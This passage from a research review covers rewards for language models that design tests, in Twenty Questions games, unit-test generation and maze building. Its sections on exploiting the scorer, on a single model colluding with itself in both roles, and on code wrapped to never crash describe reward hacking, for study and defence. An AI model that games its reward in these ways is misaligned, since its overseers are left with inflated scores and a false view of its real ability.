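| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Ignoring noise in the answers | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Keeping hypotheses that conflict with earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
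| Letting the model pick the most informative question | 70% | 50% | 42% |

The third row leaves out the second term of the EIG, so it rewards questions merely for having unpredictable answers, like the coin toss described earlier. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking whether a celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer has an uncertainty of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the celebrity's identity were known, so the gain is 0.01 bits. For celebrities, leaving out the term lowered GPT-4o's score by 22 points.

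In the last row, the model judged which of the full method's candidate questions was best. This did much worse than the calculation, even though the same model supplied the probabilities for the calculation.

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) adds planning to this approach. It builds a tree of possible answers and follow-up questions, then asks the question that leads to the largest expected gain two questions ahead. With DeepSeek-V3.2, this method solved 82.9% of Twenty Questions games and 46.0% of murder mysteries with five suspects. Prompting alone solved 57.7% and 27.6%.

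They also changed an older method that rules out a hypothesis after one contrary answer. When they softened its probabilities and let it stop at 80% confidence, its success rate in Twenty Questions rose from 60.4% to 90.1%, higher than their own method's, but it needed almost 13 questions on average instead of 7. Sloman and colleagues got a similar benefit from increasing the noise in their simulations.

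### Training the model that asks

Computing the EIG at every turn is slow. Hartmann and colleagues instead trained the questioner, so that it could ask good questions without the calculation. Their method, ASIG, uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts from the same position and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. (A designer that began with only unfair tests would get stuck, as noted earlier, but an untrained language model already asks some informative questions.)

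The model being trained also supplies the hypotheses and answer probabilities used to calculate its reward. A second part of the reward gives 5 points for naming the target and subtracts 1 point for each question that does not. Hartmann and colleagues used only this part for the first half of training because the model rarely made a guess at the start. Training more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on animals and plants, two categories it had not trained on. A 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Since both rewards were active by the end, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the EIG reward.

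Kriz and colleagues' method, AR-BED, rewards a model only for information. During training, the hypotheses and answer probabilities come from outside the model. The hypotheses are a fixed list of 200 equally probable animals. The outcome model, GPT-5, gives the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each question and animal. The scorer sums over every animal and answer, so the reward is the exact EIG for that list.

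The questioner is Gemma-4-E4B, a small model that writes out some reasoning before each question. Training lasted 250 steps and started from 1,200 positions in games played by GPT-5, with 100 of the animals as targets. The trained model solved 43.3% of games with animals that had not been targets in training, although those animals were on the list the reward used. It gained 0.48 bits per question. At that rate it would need about 16 questions to tell 200 animals apart, compared with 8 if every question halved the remaining candidates.

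The trained model, which reasoned before each question, solved more games than the untrained model in all four categories tested: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. Reasoning before each question lowered the untrained model's success rate in all four, so reasoning helped only after training. A version trained to ask questions without reasoning did better than the untrained model on animals but worse on plants.

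AR-BED also solved more games than BED-LLM and ASIG in most categories, and roughly matched ASIG on celebrities when ASIG could reason first. It took 38.9 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM, about 61 times as long. Each AR-BED training step took 47.3 seconds, compared with 136.3 for ASIG, which has to build a new list of hypotheses at each turn.

### Questions that pay off later

A reward based only on the next answer gives no credit to a question that only makes later ones useful, such as calibrating a dye before a laboratory uses it. Kriz and colleagues tested a remedy in an artificial diagnosis task with 32 diseases and three possible contexts. In each context, a different set of eight tests is informative. A separate test reveals the context but gives no information about the disease.

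One small model was trained on the gain from the next test, and another on that gain plus 90% of the gain from the test after it. The second model learned to check the context first. It identified fewer diseases than the first model after one test (3.1% against 5.2%) but more after five (75.0% against 30.2%). Each figure comes from a single training run.

In Twenty Questions, planning ahead helped much less. Over three questions, the model trained on two-step rewards gained about 0.02 bits more per question than the one trained on single-step rewards. Good early questions usually split the animals evenly, so the player seldom has a reason to ask one that gives no immediate information.

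### Expected or realised gain

In a game, the scorer knows the target and can reward the information actually gained from an answer. Kriz and colleagues did this with Blau and colleagues' reward, using the 200 animals in place of randomly drawn alternatives. This reward equals the rise in the log probability of the target, which a laboratory scorer could not compute.

If the targets are drawn with the same probabilities as the scorer's list, the realised information gain equals the expected information gain (EIG) on average. It differs only by noise, because a good question can get an unlucky answer, and training on the EIG removes that noise. With animals as targets, the model trained on the EIG solved 43.3% of games and the one trained on realised gain solved 34.0%. Training on the EIG also worked better for plants and countries, but for celebrities it solved 17.3% of games, compared with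 23.3% for realised gain.

Each figure comes from 150 games with one trained model. If the games are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is roughly 5 or 6 points. The results favour expected gain but are not conclusive.

Noise may not be the only difference between the two rewards. The targets came from 100 of the animals, while the reward's list had 200. Kriz and colleagues show that when the targets follow different probabilities from the list, the average realised reward for a question is

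EIG under the targets' probabilities + D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that the targets would give and those that the list predicts. The second term rewards questions on which the list's predictions are wrong. Suppose every training target had some feature that only half the listed animals share. A question about it would always get the answer "yes" and would not distinguish any target from another, but it would earn a full bit every time.

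This would be a flaw in training, because the mismatch arises only from how the developer chose the targets, but the same term could be useful in a laboratory. The term accounts for all of the 1.89 bits that test B averaged in the earlier example of a scorer 99% sure of a false hypothesis. A developer could offer this reward for knowing better than the scorer during training on questions with known answers, but a model might then learn the quirks of those questions instead of a general ability to spot the scorer's mistakes.

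### A list with only mammals

Kriz and colleagues also trained a model on a deliberately bad hypothesis set. They gave one model a list of 100 varied animals and another a list of 100 mammals, and drew each model's training targets from its own list. They told both models that the category was "animals".

If the list contains only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earns a reward of about zero, because the scorer already assigns "yes" a probability close to 1. About two thirds of the animals on the full list of 200 are mammals, so the same question would earn about 0.9 bits with that list. This is the missing-rival problem discussed earlier, and here it affects the reward used to train the model.

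| List used in training | Gain per question (bits) | Animal games solved |
|---|---|---|
| 200 animals | 0.48 | 43.3% |
| 100 animals | 0.48 | 41.3% |
| 100 mammals | 0.35 | 16.7% |

The team then tested the models on 25 mammals and 25 other animals that neither had seen in training. On the other animals, the mammal-trained model did worse than the same model before training. It also did worse than the animal-trained model on mammals, even though its reward covered only mammals. Kriz and colleagues suggest that a varied list exposes the model to more features, which help even within one group.

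The experiment changed both the targets and the list, so it cannot show how much of the damage came from the reward and how much from never playing games in which the target was a bird or a fish. But a laboratory that trained a designer on its own past hypotheses would make both changes too.

The list's variety mattered more than its length. Doubling the list from 100 animals to 200 hardly changed the results for animals but raised the success rate on plants from 28.0% to 40.7%.

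### Who supplies the beliefs

The four methods get their hypotheses and probabilities from different places.

| Method | When it computes the EIG | Source of the hypotheses | Source of the answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | During the game | The model that asks | The model that asks |
| CA-BED | During the game | A list given in advance | A language model |
| ASIG | During training | The model in training | The model in training |
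| AR-BED | During training | A fixed list | GPT-5 |

A language model can be a poor source of candidate hypotheses. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 times for a famous person who fitted two earlier answers, and most of the replies named one of a handful of people, such as Vincent van Gogh. Models can also propose candidates that contradict earlier answers. Told that a person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks in a list of 15 candidates, and the filter in BED-LLM removed both.

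Kriz and colleagues point out that if the model in training supplies the beliefs used to compute its reward, each update changes both the questions it asks and the standard for judging them. With an outside scorer, the same question in the same position always receives the same reward.

The AR-BED team's comparison with ASIG does not isolate this difference, because AR-BED also trains the reasoning. A fairer comparison is between the versions of each method that neither trained nor used reasoning. AR-BED's version improved on the untrained model for animals, and ASIG's did not. But the AR-BED team left out ASIG's reward for naming the target, which Hartmann and colleagues had added because their model seldom guessed. AR-BED's outside source of probabilities was also GPT-5, a much stronger model than the one being trained. Its advantage may therefore come from having better probabilities rather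 than from getting them from an outside source.

The teams also report different results for BED-LLM. Choudhury and colleagues found that it never reduced the success rate, and with a small Llama model it raised success on animals from 8% to 63%. Hartmann and colleagues' version did worse than the untrained 14-billion-parameter model on animals, and Kriz and colleagues saw only modest gains. One reason may be that the teams count successes differently. Choudhury and colleagues take a guess from the filtered list after each turn, whereas the other two teams require the model to name the target as one of its questions. BED-LLM may therefore find the answer more often than it names it in a question.

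### How a model could exploit the scorer

Training pushes a designer towards tests that the scorer overvalues, which could include repeated questions. If Davis and Rosa Parks stayed on the list of 15 after the person was known to be male, asking again whether the person was male would appear to yield 0.57 bits. A model trained on that estimate could then be rewarded for repeating the question.

ASIG has a filter against this, but a model that supplies its own probabilities can also raise its score by becoming overconfident. If it became certain which celebrities prefer thrash metal, and they made up about half the list, the expected information gain from asking about metal would rise from almost zero to almost one bit, even if the model were wrong. Hartmann and colleagues reward the questions, not the probabilities, but the same weights produce both, so training can change the probabilities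 too. Their points for naming the target limit this problem, because a model that asks uninformative questions will lose games.

AR-BED prevents this because training does not change GPT-5, but the questioner can still learn GPT-5's errors. If GPT-5 assigns a high probability to otters being cute and a low one to weasels being cute, "Is it cute?" earns a reward for separating them. The game would not expose the mistake, because the simulated answers also come from GPT-5. A person who disagrees about weasels would give answers that mislead the questioner. BED-LLM kept its advantage when Choudhury and colleagues used different models as questioner and answerer, so the method can work despite moderate disagreement.

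The list can also distort the reward. The 200 animals include both "honey bee" and "honeybee", and both the Siberian tiger and the Amur tiger, which are the same animal. Twelve of the entries are tigers, so "Is it a tiger?" is worth 0.33 bits at the start of a game, but with a single entry for all tigers it would be worth 0.05 bits. A proposer that supplied the list could steer the designer by splitting one hypothesis into a dozen minor variants.

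Comparing the reward with a measure that doesn't depend on the scorer can reveal exploitation. A model that had only learned to exploit the scorer would show a higher EIG without solving more games. AR-BED improved both for animals, plants and countries, which is evidence against large-scale exploitation in those categories. This evidence is weaker than it would be with a human opponent, because GPT-5 took part in the games.

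Arnould and colleagues report a case in which questions chosen to be informative drew out far less information, by one measure, than questions from plain prompting. The system that chose them, CA-BED, picks questions by calculation rather than through training. The researchers gave the finished conversations from the murder mysteries to a separate reasoning model and asked it to name the culprit. It was right 43.0% of the time with CA-BED's conversations and 94.9% of the time with those from plain prompting.

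They suggest that the prompted model often guessed a suspect outright and got a confirmation that the reader could use. This may be part of the reason, but the prompted model itself solved only 27.6% of the cases, and a confirmation should have helped it too. The result is a good reason to have an outside reader check any designer rewarded for information.

### From animals to patients

Two of the teams tested their models on MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before one of four answers to a medical question is chosen. Hartmann and colleagues tested the models they had trained on everyday objects and had those models choose the answers too. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger, so very little of the benefit of training carried over to medical questions.

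Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model to ask informative questions, using games of Twenty Questions about skin, nerve and digestive diseases. The model then asked each simulated patient five questions, and GPT-5 chose a diagnosis based on the answers. For 95 skin cases whose diagnoses were not on the training list, accuracy rose from 90.5% (standard error 3.0) to 94.7% (2.3). For 92 cases from other specialties, such as psychiatry and cardiology, it rose from 84.8% (3.8) to 90.2% (3.1).

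These gains amount to nine more correct diagnoses in 187 cases, from one training run. The average probability GPT-5 gave to the correct diagnosis also rose, from 76.0% to 79.2% for the skin cases and from 72.8% to 78.1% for the others. The improvement is plausible but small, and GPT-5 was already right in most cases with the untrained model's questions.

### Free questions and willing answerers

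Every question in these games takes one turn. A model can ask whether the target is one of a hundred named animals and gain a full bit, but no laboratory can run one cheap experiment that tests for any of a hundred mechanisms. The closest equivalent to an experiment's cost is ASIG's penalty of one point per question. Because the penalty is the same for every question, it can only teach the model to guess sooner, not to prefer a cheap test to an expensive one.

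The training games also have no infeasible tests, because GPT-5 always has an answer. In MediQ, the patient can reply that the answer is not in the record, and the model loses one of its five turns. The reward in Kriz and colleagues' disease games did not train their model to avoid such questions.

No one in these games defends a hypothesis. The answerer is truthful and has no stake in the outcome, and no second agent chooses the list to protect a favourite. None of the teams trained a questioner rewarded for refutations as a comparison. If such a questioner earned one point for each "no" to a guess, it could score well by naming animals at random. Asking "Is it an okapi?" at the start of a game would, on average, earn 0.995 points and provide 0.05 bits of information.

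## Test writers trained to make programs fail

The closest thing to training a model with a reward for refuting hypotheses comes from programming, where several teams have trained a language model to write tests that other models' programs fail. Each program represents the hypothesis that it solves a stated problem. Each unit test pairs an input with an expected answer and serves as an experiment on that hypothesis. If the expected answer is wrong, the test is unfair, because a correct program will fail it and so will nearly every incorrect one.

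### Two models with opposed rewards

For Code-A1, Wang and colleagues trained a code model and a test model, both starting from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model. They used 9,688 difficult Python problems, each with a *reference program* known to be correct. For each problem, the code model writes eight programs. The test model reads each program and writes eight sets of five tests for it.

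The system uses the reference program for the validity check described earlier. When it has to correct a test's expected answer, it keeps the test, but the test model loses credit for validity. Its reward for a set of tests is

R = α·V + (1 − α)·F

where V is the share of valid tests, F measures how badly the program does, and α sets the balance between them. At first, F is the share of tests that the program fails. If four tests out of five are valid and the program fails two of the five, V is 0.8 and F is 0.4, so with α at 0.5 the test model earns 0.6.

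The system also records tests that earlier programs failed. Once it has such a record for a problem, F becomes

F = ½ (pass rate on recorded tests − pass rate on new tests + 1)

A program that passes 80% of the recorded tests and 50% of the new ones gives an F of 0.65. The test model therefore earns the most reward for finding faults that the recorded tests miss.

In one problem, a program must find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. An early program passed all the human-written tests but could list the same three numbers twice. After training, the test-writing model tried the list −2, 1, 1, 1, 1 with a target of zero, which exposes the fault.

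The smallest code model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 56.95% on three programming benchmarks after this training, up from 51.21%. Training on human-written tests instead gave 56.23%. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.72% after this training and 70.37% after training on human-written tests. An opponent's tests were about as useful for training as human ones.

### When only failures pay

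Wang and colleagues also varied α. The test model's score was the share of its tests that were valid times the share of planted bugs that those valid tests caught. The small model scored 7.14 out of 100 with α at 0.5, and 3.94 with α at zero, when only failures earned a reward. The lower score is below the 4.35 it reached through supervised fine-tuning alone. With α at 1, it ended up writing trivial tests, which taught the code model little.

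The score at α = 0 is low partly because half of the measure is validity, which the reward no longer included. The experiment is also milder than rewarding refutation alone, because the system still corrected wrong answers before counting failures, so the test model could not gain reward from an unfair test at any value of α.

In another variant, the test model wrote only inputs and the reference program supplied all the answers. The test model's score fell to 2.43, but the code model's average hardly changed, at 56.59%. The test model had lost the ability to write a fair test by itself, but it was still nearly as useful for training the code model as long as the reference program kept its tests fair.

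*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward more directly. Its tester is given a problem and a faulty program, and writes one input with its expected answer. The standard reward gives credit for the right format and for a correct answer. It gives further credit if the program fails the test, but only if a reference program confirms the answer. The table compares three versions of the reward, all with the same fixed collection of faulty programs.

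| What earned credit | Expected answer correct | Input exposes the fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, and any input that exposes the fault | 44.67% | 62.56% | 30.07% |
| Only tests that do both | 67.72% | 47.53% | 29.74% |
| Standard version | 65.64% | 47.09% | 30.29% |

Rewarding the tester for any input that exposed the fault made its inputs more probing, but it often gave the wrong expected output. Li and colleagues explain that the inputs that break programs are often unusual cases, for which the right output is hard to work out. Without a reference program to catch these errors, a correct program would have failed 55% of this tester's tests, compared with 32% for the tester rewarded only when it both exposed the fault and gave the right output. The share of usable tests stayed near 30% throughout.

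This comes closest to measuring how a reward for refutation affects fairness. The tester did not gain from its wrong answers, because the reference program supplied the correct answer when the system checked whether an input exposed the fault. The extra unfair tests were a side effect of aiming at harder cases. A tester that gained from unfair tests would presumably write more of them.

Li and colleagues then added an opponent, GPT-4o-mini, which wrote new programs. The system kept those that passed the tester's latest test but failed a set of human-written tests. The share of usable tests from a 7-billion-parameter tester rose from 14.37% before training to 34.02% with a fixed collection of faulty programs, and to 36.99% with the opponent. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the opponent. When the system could make up to 30 attempts to find a program that evaded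 the tester, instead of 10, the share of inputs that exposed a fault rose by 2 points, but the share of correct answers fell by 3.4 points.

### What sight of the program adds

The Code-A1 team also hid the programs from the test model, so it had to write its tests from the problem statement alone. The code model's score on HumanEval+, a set of Python problems, fell from 72.69% to 68.66%, and its scores on the other two benchmarks fell less, by 0.3 and 1.5 points. Because the two models still had opposed rewards, these drops measure how much it helps to let the test model target a particular program.

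Wang and colleagues' reward formula shows why a single model in both roles could collude with itself if it had this advantage. Let P be the share of new tests that the program passes, and leave out the record of old tests. The program earns P, and the tests earn αV + (1 − α)(1 − P). If training credits one model with both, its total is

αP + αV + (1 − α)

which rises with P whenever α is above zero. With α at 0.5, tests that raise the pass rate by 10 points gain 0.10 for the program and cost the tester only 0.05. Easy tests are also easier to get right, so V tends to rise too. A model that can read the program can choose inputs the program already handles.

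The strength of this incentive depends on how training assigns credit. If each test received only the tester's reward and no share of the program's reward, the total would not matter and easy tests would score badly. Wang and colleagues did not measure collusion, because the model in their single-model comparison was not shown the programs it was testing.

That comparison shows that using a separate tester does not help by itself. The single blind model averaged 55.88% on the three benchmarks, while the two-model version with a blind tester averaged 55.00%. Two models did better only when the tester could read the code. For a laboratory, this suggests that a separate test designer is worth having mainly if it can see the details of the hypothesis and the proposer's evidence.

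### How a reference program changes the arithmetic

*Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) presents UTRL, a system that trains a tester that sees only the problem. UTRL first removes every test that the reference program fails. The tester's main reward, called a discrimination reward, is the share of sampled programs that fail at least one of the remaining tests. If three of five tests remain and four of six programs fail at least one of them, the reward is 0.67. Each program counts once, so another test that fails the same programs adds nothing to the reward, much as repeating an experiment adds little information.

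UTRL also rewards the tester for writing valid tests. This reward is the number of valid tests divided by the number written or by a set minimum, whichever is larger. The minimum prevents the tester from earning the full reward with one trivial test. With a minimum of ten, that test would earn 0.1 instead of 1.

The team then used the tests to choose the best of several candidate programs. Tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model improved the accuracy of the choice 3.1 times as much as tests from the same model before training. They also did better than tests from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model in general.

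These results do not contradict the case against refutation rewards, because the reference program removes the source of the trouble. Earlier, a stood for the chance that a true hypothesis fails a test and b for the chance that a false one does. Once the system has removed every test that a correct program fails, a is zero. For a program with probability p of being correct, the expected refutation pay is then (1 − p)·b, and the information gain is

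EIG = h((1 − p)·b) − (1 − p)·h(b)

Both rewards rise with b, so they rank the tests of a given program in the same order. If the program is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, a test that catches 20% of incorrect programs earns 0.10 points under the refutation reward and 0.11 bits under the information reward. One that catches 80% earns 0.40 points and 0.61 bits. The two rewards would still favor testing different programs, but in these systems the tester does not choose which program to test.

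### Tests that every program fails

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) trains its tester without a reference program. One model both writes programs and tests them, with a separate set of added weights for each role. The tester writes an input without seeing the programs and gives no expected answer. A program fails if it crashes or does not finish in time. The system runs each input on 16 programs and marks it as desirable if at least one program fails and at least one succeeds. Training makes desirable inputs more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

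Inputs that no program fails are undesirable. The system discards inputs that every program fails, because they may simply break the rules of the problem. (The pseudocode in the paper files them as undesirable instead, but in neither case does the tester earn credit.)

An information reward would treat these inputs in the same way. Suppose someone picks one of the 16 programs at random without revealing which, and the scorer wants to identify it from the result of the test. Each program either fails the input or does not, so knowing the program would settle the result. The second term of the EIG is therefore zero, and if e programs fail,

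EIG = h(e/16)

This is h(1), or zero, when all 16 programs fail, and it is also zero when none fail. An input that one or 15 programs fail is worth 0.34 bits, and one that eight fail is worth a full bit. ACE's rule gives the same credit whether one, eight or 15 programs fail, so it amounts to an information reward rounded to yes or no.

Like the information reward, ACE also misses a bug that every program shares. All 16 programs fail on the input that exposes it, so the system discards that input. UTRL would give a valid test of this kind the highest possible discrimination reward, because the reference program passes it. The reference program is in effect the missing rival hypothesis, which ACE's tester has no way to add.

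The code model could also exploit the tester's narrow definition of failure. Huang and colleagues warn that it might learn to wrap its programs in instructions that catch every error, so that they never crash even when their output is wrong. ACE has some protection against this because it also runs the programs on human-written tests with known answers, and trains only on programs that pass at least 80% of those tests.

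ACE raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, from 41.7% to 46.7%. The trained tester's contribution is less clear. In a separate comparison on CodeContests, the full method scored 34.8%, a version with randomly generated tests scored 30.7%, and a version that used the tester's inputs but didn't train it scored only 24.9%. The paper does not explain why the full method scored 34.8% in this comparison but 46.7% in the main results, even though both figures are for the same base model after five rounds of training.

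### Paying for regret

Researchers training agents in simulated worlds met the problem of impossible tests earlier. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had one agent build mazes for another to solve. If the builder earns a reward whenever the learner fails, its obvious strategy is to wall off the goal. The learner then fails every time and has nothing to learn from.

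Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner and rewards the builder for *regret*, which is the second learner's score minus the first learner's. Neither learner can solve a maze with no route to the goal, so both score the same and the builder gets no reward. The builder gets the most reward for a maze that the second learner solves and the first does not. If faster solutions score higher, the builder does best with the easiest maze of this kind, because the second learner will finish it sooner. As the first learner improves, the builder has to make harder mazes.

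The team tested the learners on mazes that people had designed, with 50 trials for each method and maze.

| How the training mazes arose | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement of walls | 0% | 0% |
| Builder paid for the learner's failures | 10% | 0% |
| Builder paid for regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

They found the same problem with a simulated hopping robot, where the opponent pushed on the robot's joints. A cap on the opponent's strength kept the task possible at first, then rose over 300 rounds of training. After that, an opponent rewarded for failures drove the robot's score to zero and kept it there, but an opponent rewarded for regret did not, even at full strength.

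The same subtraction would work on the three enzyme tests described earlier. The laboratory would run each test on the new compound and on a known blocker, and the designer's reward would be the first failure rate minus the second. At even odds, the unfair test A would receive 0.95 − 0.95 = 0. Test B would receive 0.35 and the more accurate test C would receive 0.48, so the rewards would rank the tests in the same order as EIG. A test that the laboratory cannot run on either compound would also receive 0.

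Unlike the EIG, this reward does not depend on the scorer's confidence. A designer that assigns the hypothesis probability q has an expected reward of (1 − q)(b − a). If q is 0, the designer's expected reward from test B is 0.70, even when the scorer assigns the hypothesis a probability of 99%. Regret would therefore keep the main attraction of a refutation reward, which is that a designer can be rewarded for a well-founded doubt.

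PAIRED's weakness is that its builder gets no reward for a solvable maze if neither learner can solve it, so training neglects tasks beyond the second learner's ability. In UTRL, the reference program takes the second learner's place, and it is an ideal comparison because it never fails a fair test.

### The reference that laboratories lack

All four systems for programming use known answers somewhere.

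| System | Does the tester see the program? | Where the known answers come in |
|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | Yes | A reference program checks and corrects each test |
| ATGen | Yes | A reference program must confirm the expected answer |
| UTRL | No | A reference program removes invalid tests |
| ACE | No | Human-written tests help to select programs for training |

*CURE* trains a model to write both programs and tests. It needs no reference programs, but it uses tests with known answers to label the programs that the model writes. Citing CURE, the review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) similarly warns that a system without reference code may still depend on reference supervision.

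A reference program makes tests unusually easy to check because it solves exactly the problem in question and quickly gives the right answer for any valid input. At Code-A1's settings, the system would check about nine million tests in one training run of 111 steps with 256 problems each, which is more experiments than any laboratory could run.

The nearest laboratory equivalent to a reference program is a positive control, such as the known blocker. But the control is a different compound from the one being tested. A designer rewarded for the difference between their results could choose a dose at which the known blocker works but a weaker, real blocker does not. The control would give the expected result, yet the test would wrongly count against the hypothesis that the weaker compound is a blocker. A programming test cannot go wrong in this way, because every correct program has to give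 the same answers as the reference.

Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement among several programs might one day replace the reference program. This would extend the method to problems with no known solution, but it would also hide mistakes that most of the programs share. If 15 of 16 programs have the same bug, a test with the right answer contradicts the majority and looks invalid. A laboratory that judged experiments by whether they agreed with accepted results would have the same problem, most severely with experiments that could overturn those results.

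### A comparison that these studies do not make

None of the teams described so far trained the same designer under both a refutation reward and an information reward. ATGen's three rewards come closest, but all three depend on a reference program and none measures information. Huang and colleagues compared ACE's tester with an untrained tester and a random generator. They could also have compared it with a tester trained to earn credit for every crash, including crashes on inputs that all the programs fail.

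Results from separate studies cannot show which reward is better. AR-BED, which rewards only information, raised the number of Twenty Questions games that a Gemma model won. Code-A1 improved a Qwen model's ability to find bugs. The two differ in the model, the task, the measure of success and the amount of training, so a larger gain for one would not be evidence that its reward is better. More importantly, neither experiment could have shown the failure that an information reward is supposed to prevent, in which a designer earns reward by writing unfair tests. Code-A1 corrects unfair tests, and Twenty Questions leaves little room for them because the answerer is truthful.

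Programming would be a good place to run the missing comparison, because the developer could keep the reference program out of the information reward and use it afterwards to judge the results. Three testers could start from the same model and test the same programs. The first would earn a point for every failure, even when its expected answer was wrong. The second would earn a point only for failures confirmed with the reference program. The third would be rewarded for the EIG over a pool of candidate programs. The developer would then count how many faulty programs each tester caught, and how many correct ones it rejected, with the same amount of compute.

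Based on the arithmetic, the tester rewarded for every failure should reject many correct programs. The tester rewarded for confirmed failures and the one rewarded for information should favour similar tests up to the point where half the pool fails. Beyond that, the reward for confirmed failures would keep rising while the EIG fell back towards zero, so these two testers should differ most when nearly every program in the pool is wrong.

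## How people and language models choose tests

Training a test designer starts from the habits the model already has. Psychologists have studied how people choose tests since 1960, and several teams have recently given language models similar tasks. None of these studies used a reward to train people or models to choose tests, so the results show which habits a reward would have to correct.

### Three numbers and a hidden rule

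*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) describes the best-known task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set fitted. Most people soon had a hypothesis, such as "three consecutive even numbers", and mainly proposed sets that matched it, such as 6, 8, 10. These sets always fitted the rule, and people often became quite confident. But the rule was "increasing numbers", so only a set that didn't match their hypothesis, such as 2, 4, 7, could have shown them that it was too narrow.

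Wason thought people were seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha say instead that people favour *positive tests*, cases that should fit the rule if the hypothesis is right, over *negative tests*, cases that should not. A positive test can still refute a hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. The table shows this for someone who believes the rule is "increasing by 2".

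| True rule | Can a positive test refute the hypothesis? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (hypothesis too narrow) | No | Yes, for example 2, 4, 7 |
| Consecutive even numbers (hypothesis too broad) | Yes, for example 1, 3, 5 | No |
| Three even numbers (partial overlap) | Yes, for example 1, 3, 5 | Yes, for example 4, 6, 2 |

Klayman and Ha argue that positive testing is a good general habit under common conditions. In one of their examples, an astronomer has a rule for predicting which stars have planets. Suppose 100 stars out of 1,000 have planets, and the rule picks out 100 stars, of which 60 have them. Looking at a star that the rule picks out will refute the rule 40% of the time. Looking at one of the other 900 will refute it only about 4% of the time, because 40 of them have planets. An astronomer who wanted to refute the rule should therefore use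 positive tests.

An information reward does not directly depend on whether a test is positive or negative. If "increasing by 2" and "increasing numbers" are equally likely, 6, 8, 10 earns nothing and 2, 4, 7 earns one bit. But if the scorer's only hypotheses are "increasing by 2" and "consecutive even numbers", 2, 4, 7 also earns nothing, because both rules exclude it.

People also do better when they have a rival hypothesis to test. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues, who told people that every set of numbers was either "DAX" or "MED". DAX meant increasing numbers and MED meant everything else, so the task was logically the same as Wason's. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual but were much more successful, because they treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and ran positive tests of each.

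It may also help to have someone other than the test designer propose the hypotheses. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) found that undergraduates consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses when they only had to assess them, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them. This is modest evidence, and a student assessing a hypothesis is very different from a trained model.

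### Cards that cannot refute the rule

In another of Wason's tasks, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Only the A and the 7 could refute it. Most people choose the A, and many add the 4, which is consistent with the rule whatever is on its back.

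In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that this choice makes sense if people are looking for information and assume that the features in a rule are rare. Suppose, for example, the rule is that every compound with a certain ring blocks the enzyme, and the rival hypothesis is that the ring makes no difference. Under either hypothesis, 10% of compounds have the ring and 20% block the enzyme. Each record card has a compound's structure on one side and its test result on the other. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the cards are worth the following.

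| Visible side of the card | Chance of refuting the rule | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the ring | 0.40 | 0.610 |
| Blocks the enzyme | 0 | 0.147 |
| Does not block the enzyme | 0.05 | 0.052 |
| Does not have the ring | 0 | 0.011 |

A designer rewarded for refutations would never turn over the second card, the blocker, but its expected information is nearly three times that of the third, the non-blocker. If the rule is true, half of the blockers have the ring, compared with a tenth if the ring makes no difference. The non-blocker card becomes the more informative one when both features are common. If half of all compounds had the ring and 80% blocked the enzyme, the non-blocker card would provide an expected 0.311 bits and the blocker card only 0.011.

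The order of people's choices in Wason's task fits this account but does not prove that they calculate anything. They might choose the A and the 4 only because the rule mentions vowels and even numbers.

Other measures of a test's value can also explain many of people's choices. One is *probability gain*, the increase in the chance of guessing the right answer. Suppose 70% of the plankton in a sample belong to species A and the rest to species B. Half of species A have a certain spot, and none of species B do. Looking for the spot has an EIG of 0.234 bits but no probability gain, because A is the best guess whether or not the spot is there. A quarter of species B have a certain claw, and none of species A do. Looking for the claw has an EIG of 0.141 bits, but it raises the chance of a correct guess from 70% to 77.5%.

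In *Experience Matters* (2010), Jonathan Nelson and colleagues compared these measures under conditions chosen to make them disagree. When people had learned the probabilities from examples, probability gain predicted their choices better than information gain did. People behaved differently when they were given the probabilities as written statistics. Probability gain is a simple case of the value of information for decisions, where the decision is which species to guess. Rewarding EIG can therefore favor different tests from the ones people would choose.

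### Twelve models and a rule that is always too broad to guess

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts Wason's number task for language models, using categories instead of numbers. The model sees three items, such as three birds, and has to find the hidden category they share, such as "animal". On each of up to 20 turns, it can either state a hypothesis and test three new items, or guess the category. The same model, in separate calls, judges whether the items and guesses are right.

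Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. Both are reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking before they answer. The best model without this training, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Reasoning did not help the smallest models, and GPT-5-Nano solved 12%.

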